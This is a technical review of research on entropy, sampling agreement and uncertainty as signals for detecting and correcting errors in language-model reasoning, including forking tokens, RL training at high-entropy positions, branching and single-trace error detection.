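In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. On such errors, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two question sets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This drop follows largely from the definition, which selects wrong answers whose samples all agree, while the samples for some right answers disagree. But the probability of the response also did worse on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on other errors. As models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer, but the number of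 self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Common misconceptions are a likely source of agreement on wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers that many people believe, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Multiple choice also makes agreement easier. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples and found high-agreement cases on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where 48% of the answers were wrong. According to Althoubi, the model was GPT-4.1, and shuffling the answer options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from the position of an option.

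Reasoning can make wrong answers agree more. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n samples are wrong and n(a) of them give answer a, this is

C = Σ n(a) × [n(a) − 1] / (n × [n − 1])

If three of four wrong samples are identical, C is 0.5. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, C averaged 0.38 with reasoning off and 0.51 with reasoning on. Across two model sizes and five benchmarks, C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Nine comparisons remained when both modes were restricted to problems on which each made at least two errors, and C was higher with reasoning on in all nine.

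Samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated independent draws from each model's usual distribution of answers to each question. For five open models, these draws reproduced nearly all the observed agreement. For GPT-4.1 on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, they reproduced only 59–78%, but those data came from many people's separate runs, and differences between the runs could account for the rest.

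The same preferences explain why majority voting can lower accuracy. If the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and a particular wrong one has 0.45, a single response is right 30% of the time, while a vote over many responses is almost never right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of 198 hard science problems for a small Qwen model and on 66% for a small Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose slightly because voting helped a lot on a few problems.

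Different models often make different mistakes, so comparing their answers can catch some of the errors that one model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds disagreement between models to a score based on one model's samples. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 for four of five models and lowered it slightly for the fifth.

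### The case for a single number

A system that must either answer or abstain needs the probability that its answer is right. Locating a fork helps with that decision only if it improves the estimate, and so far agreement has been hard to improve on. Agreement was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's tests. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, its AUROC was 0.92 on MATH-500 and 0.81 on the other benchmarks. A rule combining agreement with five other signals, including token entropy and log probability, did no better on average on benchmarks it had not been fitted to.

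Weighting votes by confidence also brought no significant improvement over a plain majority vote in Althoubi's tests across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so their results could not differ much. The tests did not cover methods that discard low-confidence traces before voting.

Some of agreement's weaker results reflect lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that guesses will sometimes be right, and no score can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B answered 39% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but Althoubi calculates that it knew the answer to only about 18%. Even a score that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would then have an AUROC of 0.735, so agreement's 0.605 is less poor than it looks.

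The main practical drawback of sampling is that eight samples take about eight times the computation of one. Knowing where an answer is uncertain becomes useful when the aim is to repair the answer instead of accepting or rejecting it.

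## Does high entropy mark the tokens that decide the answer?

Token entropy takes almost no extra compute to measure, while rollouts at every token can take millions of tokens per response, so a reliable link between high entropy and forks would save a lot of compute. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that a minority of high-entropy tokens, many of them connectives such as "however", steers a model's reasoning, and that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by changing what the model does at those tokens. They call them "forking tokens", but they identify them by entropy alone and do not measure whether another token would have changed the answer.

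Later work tends to conflate three claims about high-entropy tokens, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that updating a model only at these tokens works as well as updating it at every token. The second is that new continuations from these tokens reach more correct answers than continuations from elsewhere. The third is that these tokens hold the content that matters, so a trace would still lead to its answer with most of the other tokens deleted.

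### The top fifth of tokens

Wang and colleagues computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated in its reasoning mode while answering the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this field, 0.672 corresponds to 0.97 bits, the entropy of the 60/40 choice between "2024" and "2021".

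They then averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times. Words like "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose" had the highest averages, while word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest. But a connective often opens a clause, where many wordings would work, so its entropy could be high even if none of the alternatives affected the answer. Most of the entropy in a long trace must come from wording choices that don't affect the answer, since the answer itself accounts for only a few bits.

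Wang and colleagues also changed the temperature separately for tokens above and below the threshold. Lowering it hurt AIME scores more at the high-entropy tokens than at the low-entropy ones, and raising it at the low-entropy tokens could make the model write nonsense. One would expect much of this whether or not the high-entropy tokens decide answers. At a low-entropy step where three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, halving the temperature only raises the first to 0.9998. Raising the temperature at low-entropy tokens makes mistakes more likely at four-fifths of all steps.

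### Checking the candidates with rollouts

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, object that entropy is also high where a model is choosing between synonyms. In one of their examples, a model split its probability between "company" and "company's", so entropy was high even though the choice didn't affect the answer. Their alternative, rollout-based forking token detection, starts from a response generated by greedy decoding.

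1. The software takes the five positions with the highest entropy.
2. At each position it substitutes, one at a time, the three most probable alternatives to the original token.
3. The model writes ten continuations after each substitute, at a temperature of 0.7.
4. If more than half of the continuations after any one substitute end in a different answer from the original response, the position counts as a fork.

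This test takes 150 rollouts per response. Pang and colleagues applied it to versions of Qwen3-8B trained to judge whether two numbers in companies' financial documents refer to the same fact. In a model trained on human-written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, the forks were mostly words specific to the task, such as "different", "not" and "annual". In a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, connectives such as "but", "if" and "because" were prominent among the forks. So a test based on answers can identify connectives as forks, at least in some models.

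The test can also produce false alarms, because it does not sample continuations from the original token for comparison. Suppose the greedy response ends in "yes", but 60% of sampled continuations from some point end in "no" whichever token comes next. Substituting "company's" for "company" there would probably count as a fork, which is the mistake the method was meant to prevent. Ten continuations is also a small sample. If each of three substitutes had a true 40% chance of leading to another answer, at least one would pass the threshold by chance 42% of the time.

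The search begins with the five most uncertain positions, so it doesn't test forks with lower entropy. A 90/10 choice between two answers has an entropy of 0.47 bits, well below Wang and colleagues' top fifth. Pang and colleagues do not report what share of their candidates failed the test, so their work shows that entropy can mislead but not how often.

### Where to train

The best evidence for Wang and colleagues' view comes from training. They used DAPO, a version of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It compares each attempt with the group of attempts at the same problem and gives it a score called its advantage:

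Advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if negative. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it is part of a decisive step or just a comma. Wang and colleagues' only change was to set the update to zero for all tokens outside the top 20% by entropy in each batch.

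| | All tokens | Top 20% only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 45.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, average of six maths benchmarks | 66.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, average of six | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, average of six | 53.7% | 54.2% |

Discarding four-fifths of the tokens did no harm overall, and it helped the larger models. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the discarded 80% gave much worse results. Keeping the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens gave similar scores for that model. Training on the highest-entropy tokens also helped the 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems, although all the training problems were mathematical. The method also scored higher with Llama-3.1-8B, but both versions scored so low on AIME that Wang and colleagues find this result less convincing.

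Part of this follows from the arithmetic of training. When the model has written token w, the update pushes the logit of each token v in proportion to

advantage × (1 − p(v)) if v = w, and advantage × (−p(v)) otherwise

Leaving the advantage aside, the average squared size of this push is 1 − Σ p(v)², which is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and 0.02 for a 99/1 choice. Low-entropy tokens therefore contribute little to training even when included. Dropping them should do little harm, and training on them alone should achieve little, whether or not any token is a fork.

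The arithmetic does not explain why the larger models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that updating only the top 20% preserved more exploration, since the models' overall entropy stayed higher for much of the training. Responses also grew longer, by 24% for the largest model and 61% for the middle one. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the smallest model's responses grew by 37% and it hardly improved.

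*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) examined where reinforcement learning changes a model, using four pairs of a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The base model wrote solutions to MATH-500 problems, and the researchers recorded which token the trained model ranked first at each step. The two models' top-ranked tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. At these positions, the trained model's top token was typically the base model's second or third, and entropy was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. Some of this difference in entropy is unavoidable, because a small change in probabilities can change the top-ranked token only where two tokens are already close.

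In one experiment, Akgül and colleagues substituted the trained model's token wherever it differed from the base model's, and recovered the trained model's accuracy exactly. Under greedy decoding, this procedure reproduces the trained model's response, so the accuracy could hardly have differed. In a more informative experiment, they substituted the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, which affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one of the four model pairs, came close in another, and clearly improved on the base model in the other two.

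Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning in these models therefore seems to lie at high-entropy positions. The trained model supplied the tokens at those positions, since entropy does not show which token to write. Akgül and colleagues then built ReasonMaxxer, which trains a base model only at high-entropy positions in a few hundred of its own responses. They report that it matches or exceeds full reinforcement learning on maths benchmarks at about a thousandth of the training cost. This is quite strong evidence that training helps mainly at high-entropy positions, but a position can be useful to train on average without deciding the answer in any particular response.

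### Which uncertainty to keep

If high-entropy tokens are where a model learns, it may seem that training should keep entropy high. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show why total entropy is a poor guide. Let p₊ be the probability of a right answer and p₋ the probability of a wrong one. The entropy of complete responses to a question then splits exactly into three parts:

H(response) = H(right or wrong) + p₊ × H(response | right) + p₋ × H(response | wrong)

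They divide the middle part further by whether the reasoning is valid and which solution strategy it uses. The rest is variation in how the model carries out one strategy. The table gives an invented example in which each strategy has only one wording.

| | Before training | Fewer errors | Fewer strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a right answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Correct strategies, equally likely | 4 | 4 | 1 |
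| Wrong responses, equally likely | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Total entropy | 4.0 bits | 2.7 bits | 2.7 bits |

Entropy falls by the same amount in a model that has learned to avoid mistakes as in one that has lost three ways of solving the problem.

Yu, Li and Wu trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six reinforcement learning methods. Neither the methods' final accuracy nor their ranking by accuracy tracked entropy. GTPO drove token entropy almost to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of MATH500 problems. Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest entropy and the best average accuracy among the smaller models, but its larger model broke down late in training. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

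They also averaged token entropy over right and wrong responses separately, and it was higher in wrong responses for all 12 trained models. When they compared responses to the same questions, the difference remained statistically clear for 10 models. High entropy can therefore reflect a model that is struggling as well as one with several good options. The next section covers whether this helps to detect errors. Where they could measure the range of correct strategies, every trained model used a narrower range than before training. These findings concern averages over whole responses, so they do not identify which tokens to train or where to branch.

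### Where to branch

In tree-structured training, a model writes a complete response, starts new continuations from several points within it, and learns from the whole tree. The highest-entropy tokens are a common choice for these branch points. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, found that these tokens bunch together, so several branches explore almost the same place. With four branch points per response, 24% of pairs were separated by at most 5% of the response's length, compared with 9% when the points were chosen at random.

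Their remedy is to average the token entropy within each sentence and branch at the start of the most uncertain sentences. To compare the options, they had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write one response to each AIME 2026 problem, then added four continuations at each of four branch points. The table shows how often at least one of the 17 resulting responses was correct. It also gives a Qwen2.5-3B base model's average accuracy on MATH500 after training with each kind of branching.

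| Branch points | AIME 2026, at least one correct | MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 61.5% |
| Evenly spaced | 13.3% | 61.1% |
| Steps that later text attends to most | 14.7% | 62.1% |
| Highest token entropy | 12.0% | 61.3% |
| Highest token entropy, at least 10% apart | 15.3% | not tested |
| Highest sentence entropy | 17.3% | 63.5% |

Branching at high-entropy tokens did worse than branching at evenly spaced points on AIME, and no better than branching at random points in training. Forcing the chosen tokens apart helped, so bunching was a large part of the problem. High-entropy branching produced the most varied text immediately afterwards, as measured by the similarity of text embeddings, but this variety did not lead to more correct answers.

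The AIME figures come from five repetitions of 30 problems, so the gap between token and sentence entropy is 8 successes in 150 attempts. The order of the middle rows could easily change. Still, these results give no evidence that the highest-entropy tokens are especially good places to branch, at least for small models.

Branching can also happen while a model is answering a user. Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Aware Branching for Improved Mathematical Reasoning*, were encouraged by finding mistakes at 39 of 50 uncertainty spikes they inspected. Their method pauses at a token if both its entropy H and its varentropy exceed set thresholds. Varentropy is the variance of surprisal across the possible tokens:

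V = Σ p(w) × (−log₂ p(w) − H)²

The model then completes the sentence starting from each of the five most probable tokens, and a second model selects which sentence to keep.

For general maths problems, the thresholds were 2 bits of entropy and a varentropy of 6. The long-tailed distribution from the second section, with one token at 0.7 and thirty at 0.01, exceeds both, with an entropy of 2.35 bits and a varentropy of 7.9. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit and a varentropy of 0, so it never triggers a branch, even if the two tokens lead to different answers. The choice between "2024" and "2021" wouldn't trigger one either.

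The method raised accuracy in most of the tests with three Llama models. Its largest gain was on mock questions from level II of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, where the 8-billion-parameter model went from 31.3% to 35.8%, or about 8 more correct answers out of 176. The gains depended heavily on the judge. On the same exam, all three models did slightly worse than greedy decoding when they judged their own branches, and also when the software kept the branch with the lowest uncertainty. Li, Callanan and colleagues did not test the same judges on branches that began at random positions, so the gains may come more from the judge than from where the branches began.

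### Which tokens hold the content

To shorten reasoning traces, some researchers delete low-entropy text because they consider it predictable and therefore redundant, while others delete high-entropy text because they consider it noise. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares both methods with random deletion, a control that most earlier work lacked.

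The researchers tested six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families on maths problems, logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and science questions (GPQA Diamond). They sampled eight traces per question, kept between 1% and 90% of each trace, and made the model answer immediately from what was left. To calculate the score, they divided the accuracy with the shortened traces by the accuracy with the full traces, then averaged the result over all the amounts kept.

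Selecting whole sentences by entropy generally worked no better than selecting them at random. On AIME 2025, random selection scored between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the model. Keeping the highest-entropy sentences lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.08 in all six models. Keeping the lowest-entropy sentences made little difference in four models and lowered the score by about 0.13 in the other two. On the logic puzzles, random selection did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by small margins. The abstract's claim that entropy has no advantage in any setting is slightly too strong, since entropy scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher than random selection in a few combinations.

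Individual tokens gave a different result, but only in maths. For the smaller Qwen model on AIME 2025, the lowest-entropy tokens scored 0.82, random tokens 0.49 and the highest-entropy tokens 0.13. When the researchers excluded numbers from the low-entropy tokens, the score fell to zero. On science questions, excluding numbers barely changed this model's score. The value of low-entropy tokens in maths therefore seems to depend on the numbers among them.

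The researchers say digits have low entropy because there are only ten of them. That cannot be the full reason, since ten equally likely digits would have an entropy of 3.3 bits. Many digits in a solution must also be predictable because they repeat or follow from earlier ones.

Numbers alone were not enough either, scoring 0.05 in the same test, perhaps because a string of bare digits is unreadable. To separate readability from content, the researchers ran each model on its full trace, saved the activations (the internal vectors it computes at every token), and inserted them at the tokens they had kept. The table shows how much of a trace the models needed, on average, to retain at least 90% of their full accuracy on AIME 2025.

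| Tokens kept | Text only | With original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Lowest entropy, no numbers | full trace | 70% |
| Numbers only | full trace | 9% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

When tokens kept their original activations, numbers were by far the most useful and high-entropy tokens the least. Each saved activation can contain information from all the text before it, so the 9% figure does not mean that the other 91% of the trace was unnecessary. The result also usually appears before the end of the trace, so keeping the numbers often keeps the answer, and the activations may help the model identify which number that is.

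These results are evidence against the claim that high-entropy tokens hold the content of a trace, but not against forks. Once a model has written "2021", the sentences that follow will probably mention Queen Elizabeth, so the year decides the outcome even though someone could delete it from the finished trace without changing the answer. Digits can also contain a result that an earlier choice made likely, as in the binary-digits problem, where the model had already decided to convert through decimal before it did the calculation.

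## Can the uncertainty in one reasoning trace reveal a wrong answer?

Comparing several samples detects errors well, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Entropy and surprisal can be calculated from a single response. Averaging them hides most of the detail, so researchers have tried keeping only the peaks, using only the early part of a response, or measuring how uncertainty rises and falls.

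### TRACE

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score a response using three summaries of its token-level signals. The first, D, is based on token entropy and gives more weight to earlier tokens. The second, M, is the entropy of the most uncertain run of four consecutive tokens. The third, L, is the total surprisal divided by the fourth root of the number of tokens. The weights are fixed:

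R = 0.4 × D + 0.4 × M + 0.2 × L

Confidence = exp(−R)

Suppose every token in a response has an entropy of 0.05 except one, which has 1.5. The mean entropy is 0.12 if the response has 20 tokens and 0.05 if it has 400, but the most uncertain run of four tokens averages 0.41 in both. M therefore still shows a peak that the mean dilutes in a long response, although a longer response also has more chances of containing a harmless peak. L depends heavily on length. If every token has the same surprisal, a response 16 times as long has an L eight times as high.

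A second version, TRACE+, is a logistic regression trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Its eight features are the entropy of the first three tokens, the mean entropy, the logarithm of the response's length, the slope of entropy over the response, and four scores that give more weight to early tokens, two based on entropy and two on surprisal.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multilingual questions about short passages (MLQA), school arithmetic (SVAMP), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. TRACE+ was trained on 35% of the answers. The Brier scores were calculated after a calibration step that used the same labelled answers for every method.

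| | MLQA AUROC | SVAMP AUROC | TriviaQA AUROC | TruthfulQA AUROC | Average AUROC | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.697 | 0.816 | 0.796 | 0.626 | 0.734 | 0.168 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.820 | 0.613 | 0.735 | 0.168 |
| Entropy in a moving window | 0.753 | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.625 | 0.754 | 0.159 |
| Total log probability | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.619 | 0.758 | 0.149 |
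| TRACE | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.641 | 0.772 | 0.154 |
| TRACE+ | 0.803 | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.792 | 0.137 |

The highest single peak does better than the mean on MLQA and TriviaQA but worse on arithmetic, and is no better on average. TRACE ranks answers slightly better than total log probability but has a worse Brier score. TRACE+ is best on both averages, though it combines eight features with trained weights, while the other rows are single scores. It also beats two other methods that learn from labels. One of these, a classifier trained on the model's internal states, has an average AUROC of 0.766.

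Length contributes more to TRACE+ than any of the local features. Without length, the average AUROC falls to 0.757, about the same as total log probability. Removing the early-weighted entropy features lowers it only to 0.786, and removing the slope or the early-weighted surprisal makes no difference. In the paper's results for long answers, TRACE+ scored 0.741, below the 0.752 scored by MARS, a method that weights tokens by their contribution to the meaning. The paper nevertheless claims that TRACE+ has the highest AUROC among short, medium and long answers, and argues from this that TRACE+ is not simply measuring length.

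Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that peaks matter. They sorted answers by average risk, then by how far the riskiest part of each answer exceeded its average. In the third with the lowest average risk, 55% of answers with a pronounced peak were wrong, compared with 22% of those without one. The answers with a pronounced peak also had a somewhat higher average risk, so the two groups were not perfectly matched. But in the third with the highest average risk, answers with large peaks were wrong slightly more often despite having a lower average. Adding the size of the peak to the average raised the AUROC from 0.774 to 0.808.

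If TRACE works by catching local mistakes, it should do better on errors confined to a number, a name or a single claim than on answers that are wrong throughout. Only TRACE+ showed this difference, with an AUROC of 0.805 on local errors and 0.744 on the others. The version without labels scored 0.796 on both. Among local errors, TRACE+ reached 0.927 for numbers and arithmetic but only 0.607 for unsupported factual claims. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with biographies, where a model could state a false association with little uncertainty.

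In tests on seven other models, TRACE+ had an average AUROC of 0.817, against 0.764 for the best competing method on each model. This advantage depends on having labelled answers from the same task. When Xu and colleagues held out each of the four question sets in turn and trained TRACE+ on the other three, its AUROC was 0.016 higher than the best competing method's on TruthfulQA and within 0.003 of it on the other sets. Its Brier score on MLQA was much worse, at 0.347 against 0.264 for the best competing method.

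Most of these questions need little reasoning. In a long trace, it may also matter when the warning appears.

### Committed and persistent failures

Thoria and colleagues propose that reasoning fails in two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, so the early part of the trace gives the best warning. In a persistent failure, the model stays uncertain, and detecting the error requires the whole trace.

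The researchers test this with the four signals introduced in the second section (entropy, margin, top-token surprisal and the 90% token count) and a fifth, the share of recorded candidates whose probability is at least 90% of the top token's. For each signal, they take the mean and the maximum over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. A logistic regression uses these ten features to predict whether the answer is wrong. Treating wrong answers as the positive class, they compare its PR-AUC with the PR-AUC from the same features computed over the whole trace.

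Their main analysis covers 23 combinations of model and benchmark, four of which come from splitting one model's MATH-500 results by difficulty. They classify 14 as committed and nine as persistent. With Gemma 4 31B on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the PR-AUC fell from 0.430 after 256 tokens to 0.374 for the whole trace. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.76 after 128 tokens to 0.82 for the whole trace.

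The statistical support for the committed class is partly circular, because a combination counts as committed only if some early window has a higher PR-AUC than the whole trace. The paper reports that this difference was positive in all 14 committed combinations, with a p-value of 0.00006, the chance of 14 heads in 14 fair coin tosses. But a combination with a negative difference could not have entered the class.

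Choosing the best of several windows adds to the problem. If six independent comparisons each had an even chance of favouring the early window, at least one would do so 98% of the time. Real windows overlap, so the chance would be lower but still well above half.

A second test reaches 20 correct predictions out of 23 by adding nine persistent combinations, for which the framework predicts a negative difference. Six of the nine were negative, but fair coin tosses would give six or more about 25% of the time, and even the definition of these combinations included the sign of the difference. The pooled gain of 0.013 in PR-AUC (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020) covers only the committed combinations, so it is probably too high. A fairer test would classify each combination using half the questions and measure the difference on the other half.

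The boundary between the classes is also unclear. With Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA Diamond, the first 400 tokens scored 0.029 higher than the whole trace, but the paper classifies this combination as persistent because the estimate was so noisy. It classifies GPT-4o on the same benchmark as committed, although the gain was only 0.005.

Some early signals look stronger than the whole trace. The gain in PR-AUC was 0.056 for Gemma on LiveCodeBench and 0.060 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, but they do not account for having chosen the best window. A peak in PR-AUC also does not show when the model settled on its answer. An ideal predictor could ignore later text, so more text would not make it worse. These predictors get worse because averaging over the whole trace dilutes the early signal. Finding when the model settled requires rollouts or the model's activations, which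 the next section discusses.

Thoria and colleagues also compared their token-level features with agreement across 15 samples, using three models on GPQA Diamond. The features had a PR-AUC of about 0.42, compared with about 0.78 for agreement. Adding the features to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma, 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.045 for Qwen3.5-122B, but each 95% interval included zero. Under their framework, agreement should be unreliable for committed failures, but it was a much better signal than the features even for Gemma, the only one of the three models classed as committed. Gemma also gained the least from adding the features.

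The features may still save computation by identifying questions that don't need more samples. For Gemma, skipping the extra samples on the 30% of questions with the most confident single traces missed none of the 20 errors made by majority voting. With only 20 errors, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. At this 30% level, the features worked equally well when computed over the whole trace up to the final answer, so the saving did not require finding a commitment point.

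### The shape of the uncertainty

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat uncertainty as a time series. At every token they measure three things: the entropy; p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token; and how strongly small changes in the model's weights would affect p. At each token they also take the same measurements for the answer the model eventually gives, as if it had to answer at that point. They then reduce each of the six series to five numbers: its averages over the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and r², which measures how closely it follows a straight line.

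A logistic regression on these 30 features predicted whether the answer was right. The table compares its AUROC with that of Self-Certainty, an untrained score that averages how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. ProntoQA is a set of small logic problems.

| | GSM8K, 30 features | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, 30 features | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
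| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The features worked fairly well on school maths, but on logic problems they were close to chance for two of the five models. Most of the predictive power came from uncertainty about the next token rather than about the eventual answer. With only the first 300 tokens, the features still reached an AUROC as high as 0.801 on GSM8K. However, a model may need only a few hundred tokens to solve a school problem, so the first 300 may cover much of its reasoning.

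Much of the signal comes from the level of uncertainty, which was mostly higher in wrong traces from beginning to end. As for shape, uncertainty usually fell less steeply in wrong traces. How straight the fall was gave no consistent signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, right traces were closer to a straight line, while in the reasoning models wrong traces were. (The paper's discussion section associates a steeper slope with wrong answers, which contradicts its own abstract and results.)

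A straight line may also be a poor description of how uncertainty changes. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured uncertainty about the answer at successive steps in 100 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. On average, it stayed high for a while, then dropped abruptly to a stable low level. For traces like this, r² mainly indicates when the drop happened. A straight-line fit has an r² of 0.75 if uncertainty falls in a single drop halfway through the trace, but 0.27 if the drop comes after a tenth of the trace.

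*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) uses a simpler feature: whether the entropy of the final answer falls at every step. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, the odds of a right answer were 2.5 times as high when it did. If 80% of the other solutions were right, for instance, about 91% of these would be. The size of the total drop was almost unrelated to correctness. Accepting only the 74% of answers whose entropy fell at every step raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when selecting by reasoning length.

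Length may still account for part of this, because a short solution has fewer chances to break the pattern. Four readings in random order have a 1 in 24 chance of falling steadily, compared with 1 in 720 for six. The method also uses about 1,500 tokens per question to estimate the answer's entropy after each step, while token entropy requires no extra tokens.

*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that token entropy drops more often and further in correct traces than in wrong ones. On AIME 2024, the running average of entropy also fell more sharply in correct traces. But the comparison pools all the problems, and correct traces come disproportionately from the easier ones, so part of the difference could be due to problem difficulty. The same objection applies to most AUROCs in this area. A signal that tracks question difficulty can be useful for deciding which answers to trust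 without showing that anything went wrong in a particular trace.

Counting drops has another difficulty. Over a whole trace,

sum of drops − sum of rises = first entropy − last entropy

The right-hand side is at most a few bits, while both sums can be very large over thousands of tokens. If one trace has a larger total drop than another, its total rise must therefore be larger by almost the same amount, so the total drop mostly measures how much entropy fluctuates. Jiang and colleagues use the drops as a training reward, but only for responses already known to be correct, so their training results do not show whether drops can detect errors.

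In short answers, a fall in entropy can be a bad sign. Xu and colleagues compared TRACE with a baseline that used the slope of entropy, treating a steeper fall as a sign of confidence. The baseline's AUROC averaged 0.366 and was 0.235 on TriviaQA. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that entropy tended to fall more steeply in wrong answers than in correct ones. The likely reason is that entropy can fall steeply only if it starts high, and a short factual answer that starts with high entropy is often a guess.

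### Where errors begin

Predicting that a trace will end in a wrong answer is easier than finding the mistake in it. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first wrong step in traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on competition maths. They divided each trace at blank lines, Gemini 3 Pro labelled each segment valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. They counted an error as starting wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one.

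More than 85% of these errors began in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of the traces, only one segment was invalid, and the later segments followed consistently from it. Wrong traces had many more segments than correct ones, and most of the extra length came after the first error.

The extra length makes errors look earlier. An error in the 20th segment is halfway through a trace of 40 segments, but only 20% of the way through if the mistake leads the model to write 100. Counting segments from the start to locate errors would separate the two effects.

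Average entropy rose sharply where errors began and was higher in invalid segments overall. However, a rise that is clear on average can still be a poor way to find errors in a single trace. Suppose a trace has 100 segments, one of which contains an error, and we flag the 10% with the highest entropy. Even if the flagged segments include the error, nine of the ten flags will be false.

A worked example from Grünefeld and colleagues shows the same problem. Qwen3 had to calculate how much more likely one result of rolling a die was than another. It correctly calculated probabilities of 50% and 25%, then considered whether to give the difference or the ratio. In one trace it chose the ratio and answered 200% instead of the correct 25%. Uncertainty at that choice rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the largest peaks came at the start of the trace and at the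 heading before the final answer, where there was no error. Similar peaks also appeared in a trace that reached the correct answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model could still recover by sampling new continuations from the last valid segment before each error. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. Lin and colleagues found a share of over 90% when they barred a critical token and made 64 attempts. The figures are not directly comparable, because the chance of at least one success depends on the number of attempts, the model and where the continuations begin.

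Zhu and colleagues then built GUARD, which intervenes when the first token of a new segment has higher entropy than 90% of the tokens so far. It generates three continuations of up to 200 tokens. One is the model's ordinary greedy continuation, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy. Once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token budget, GUARD ends the reasoning the next time the model writes "Wait".

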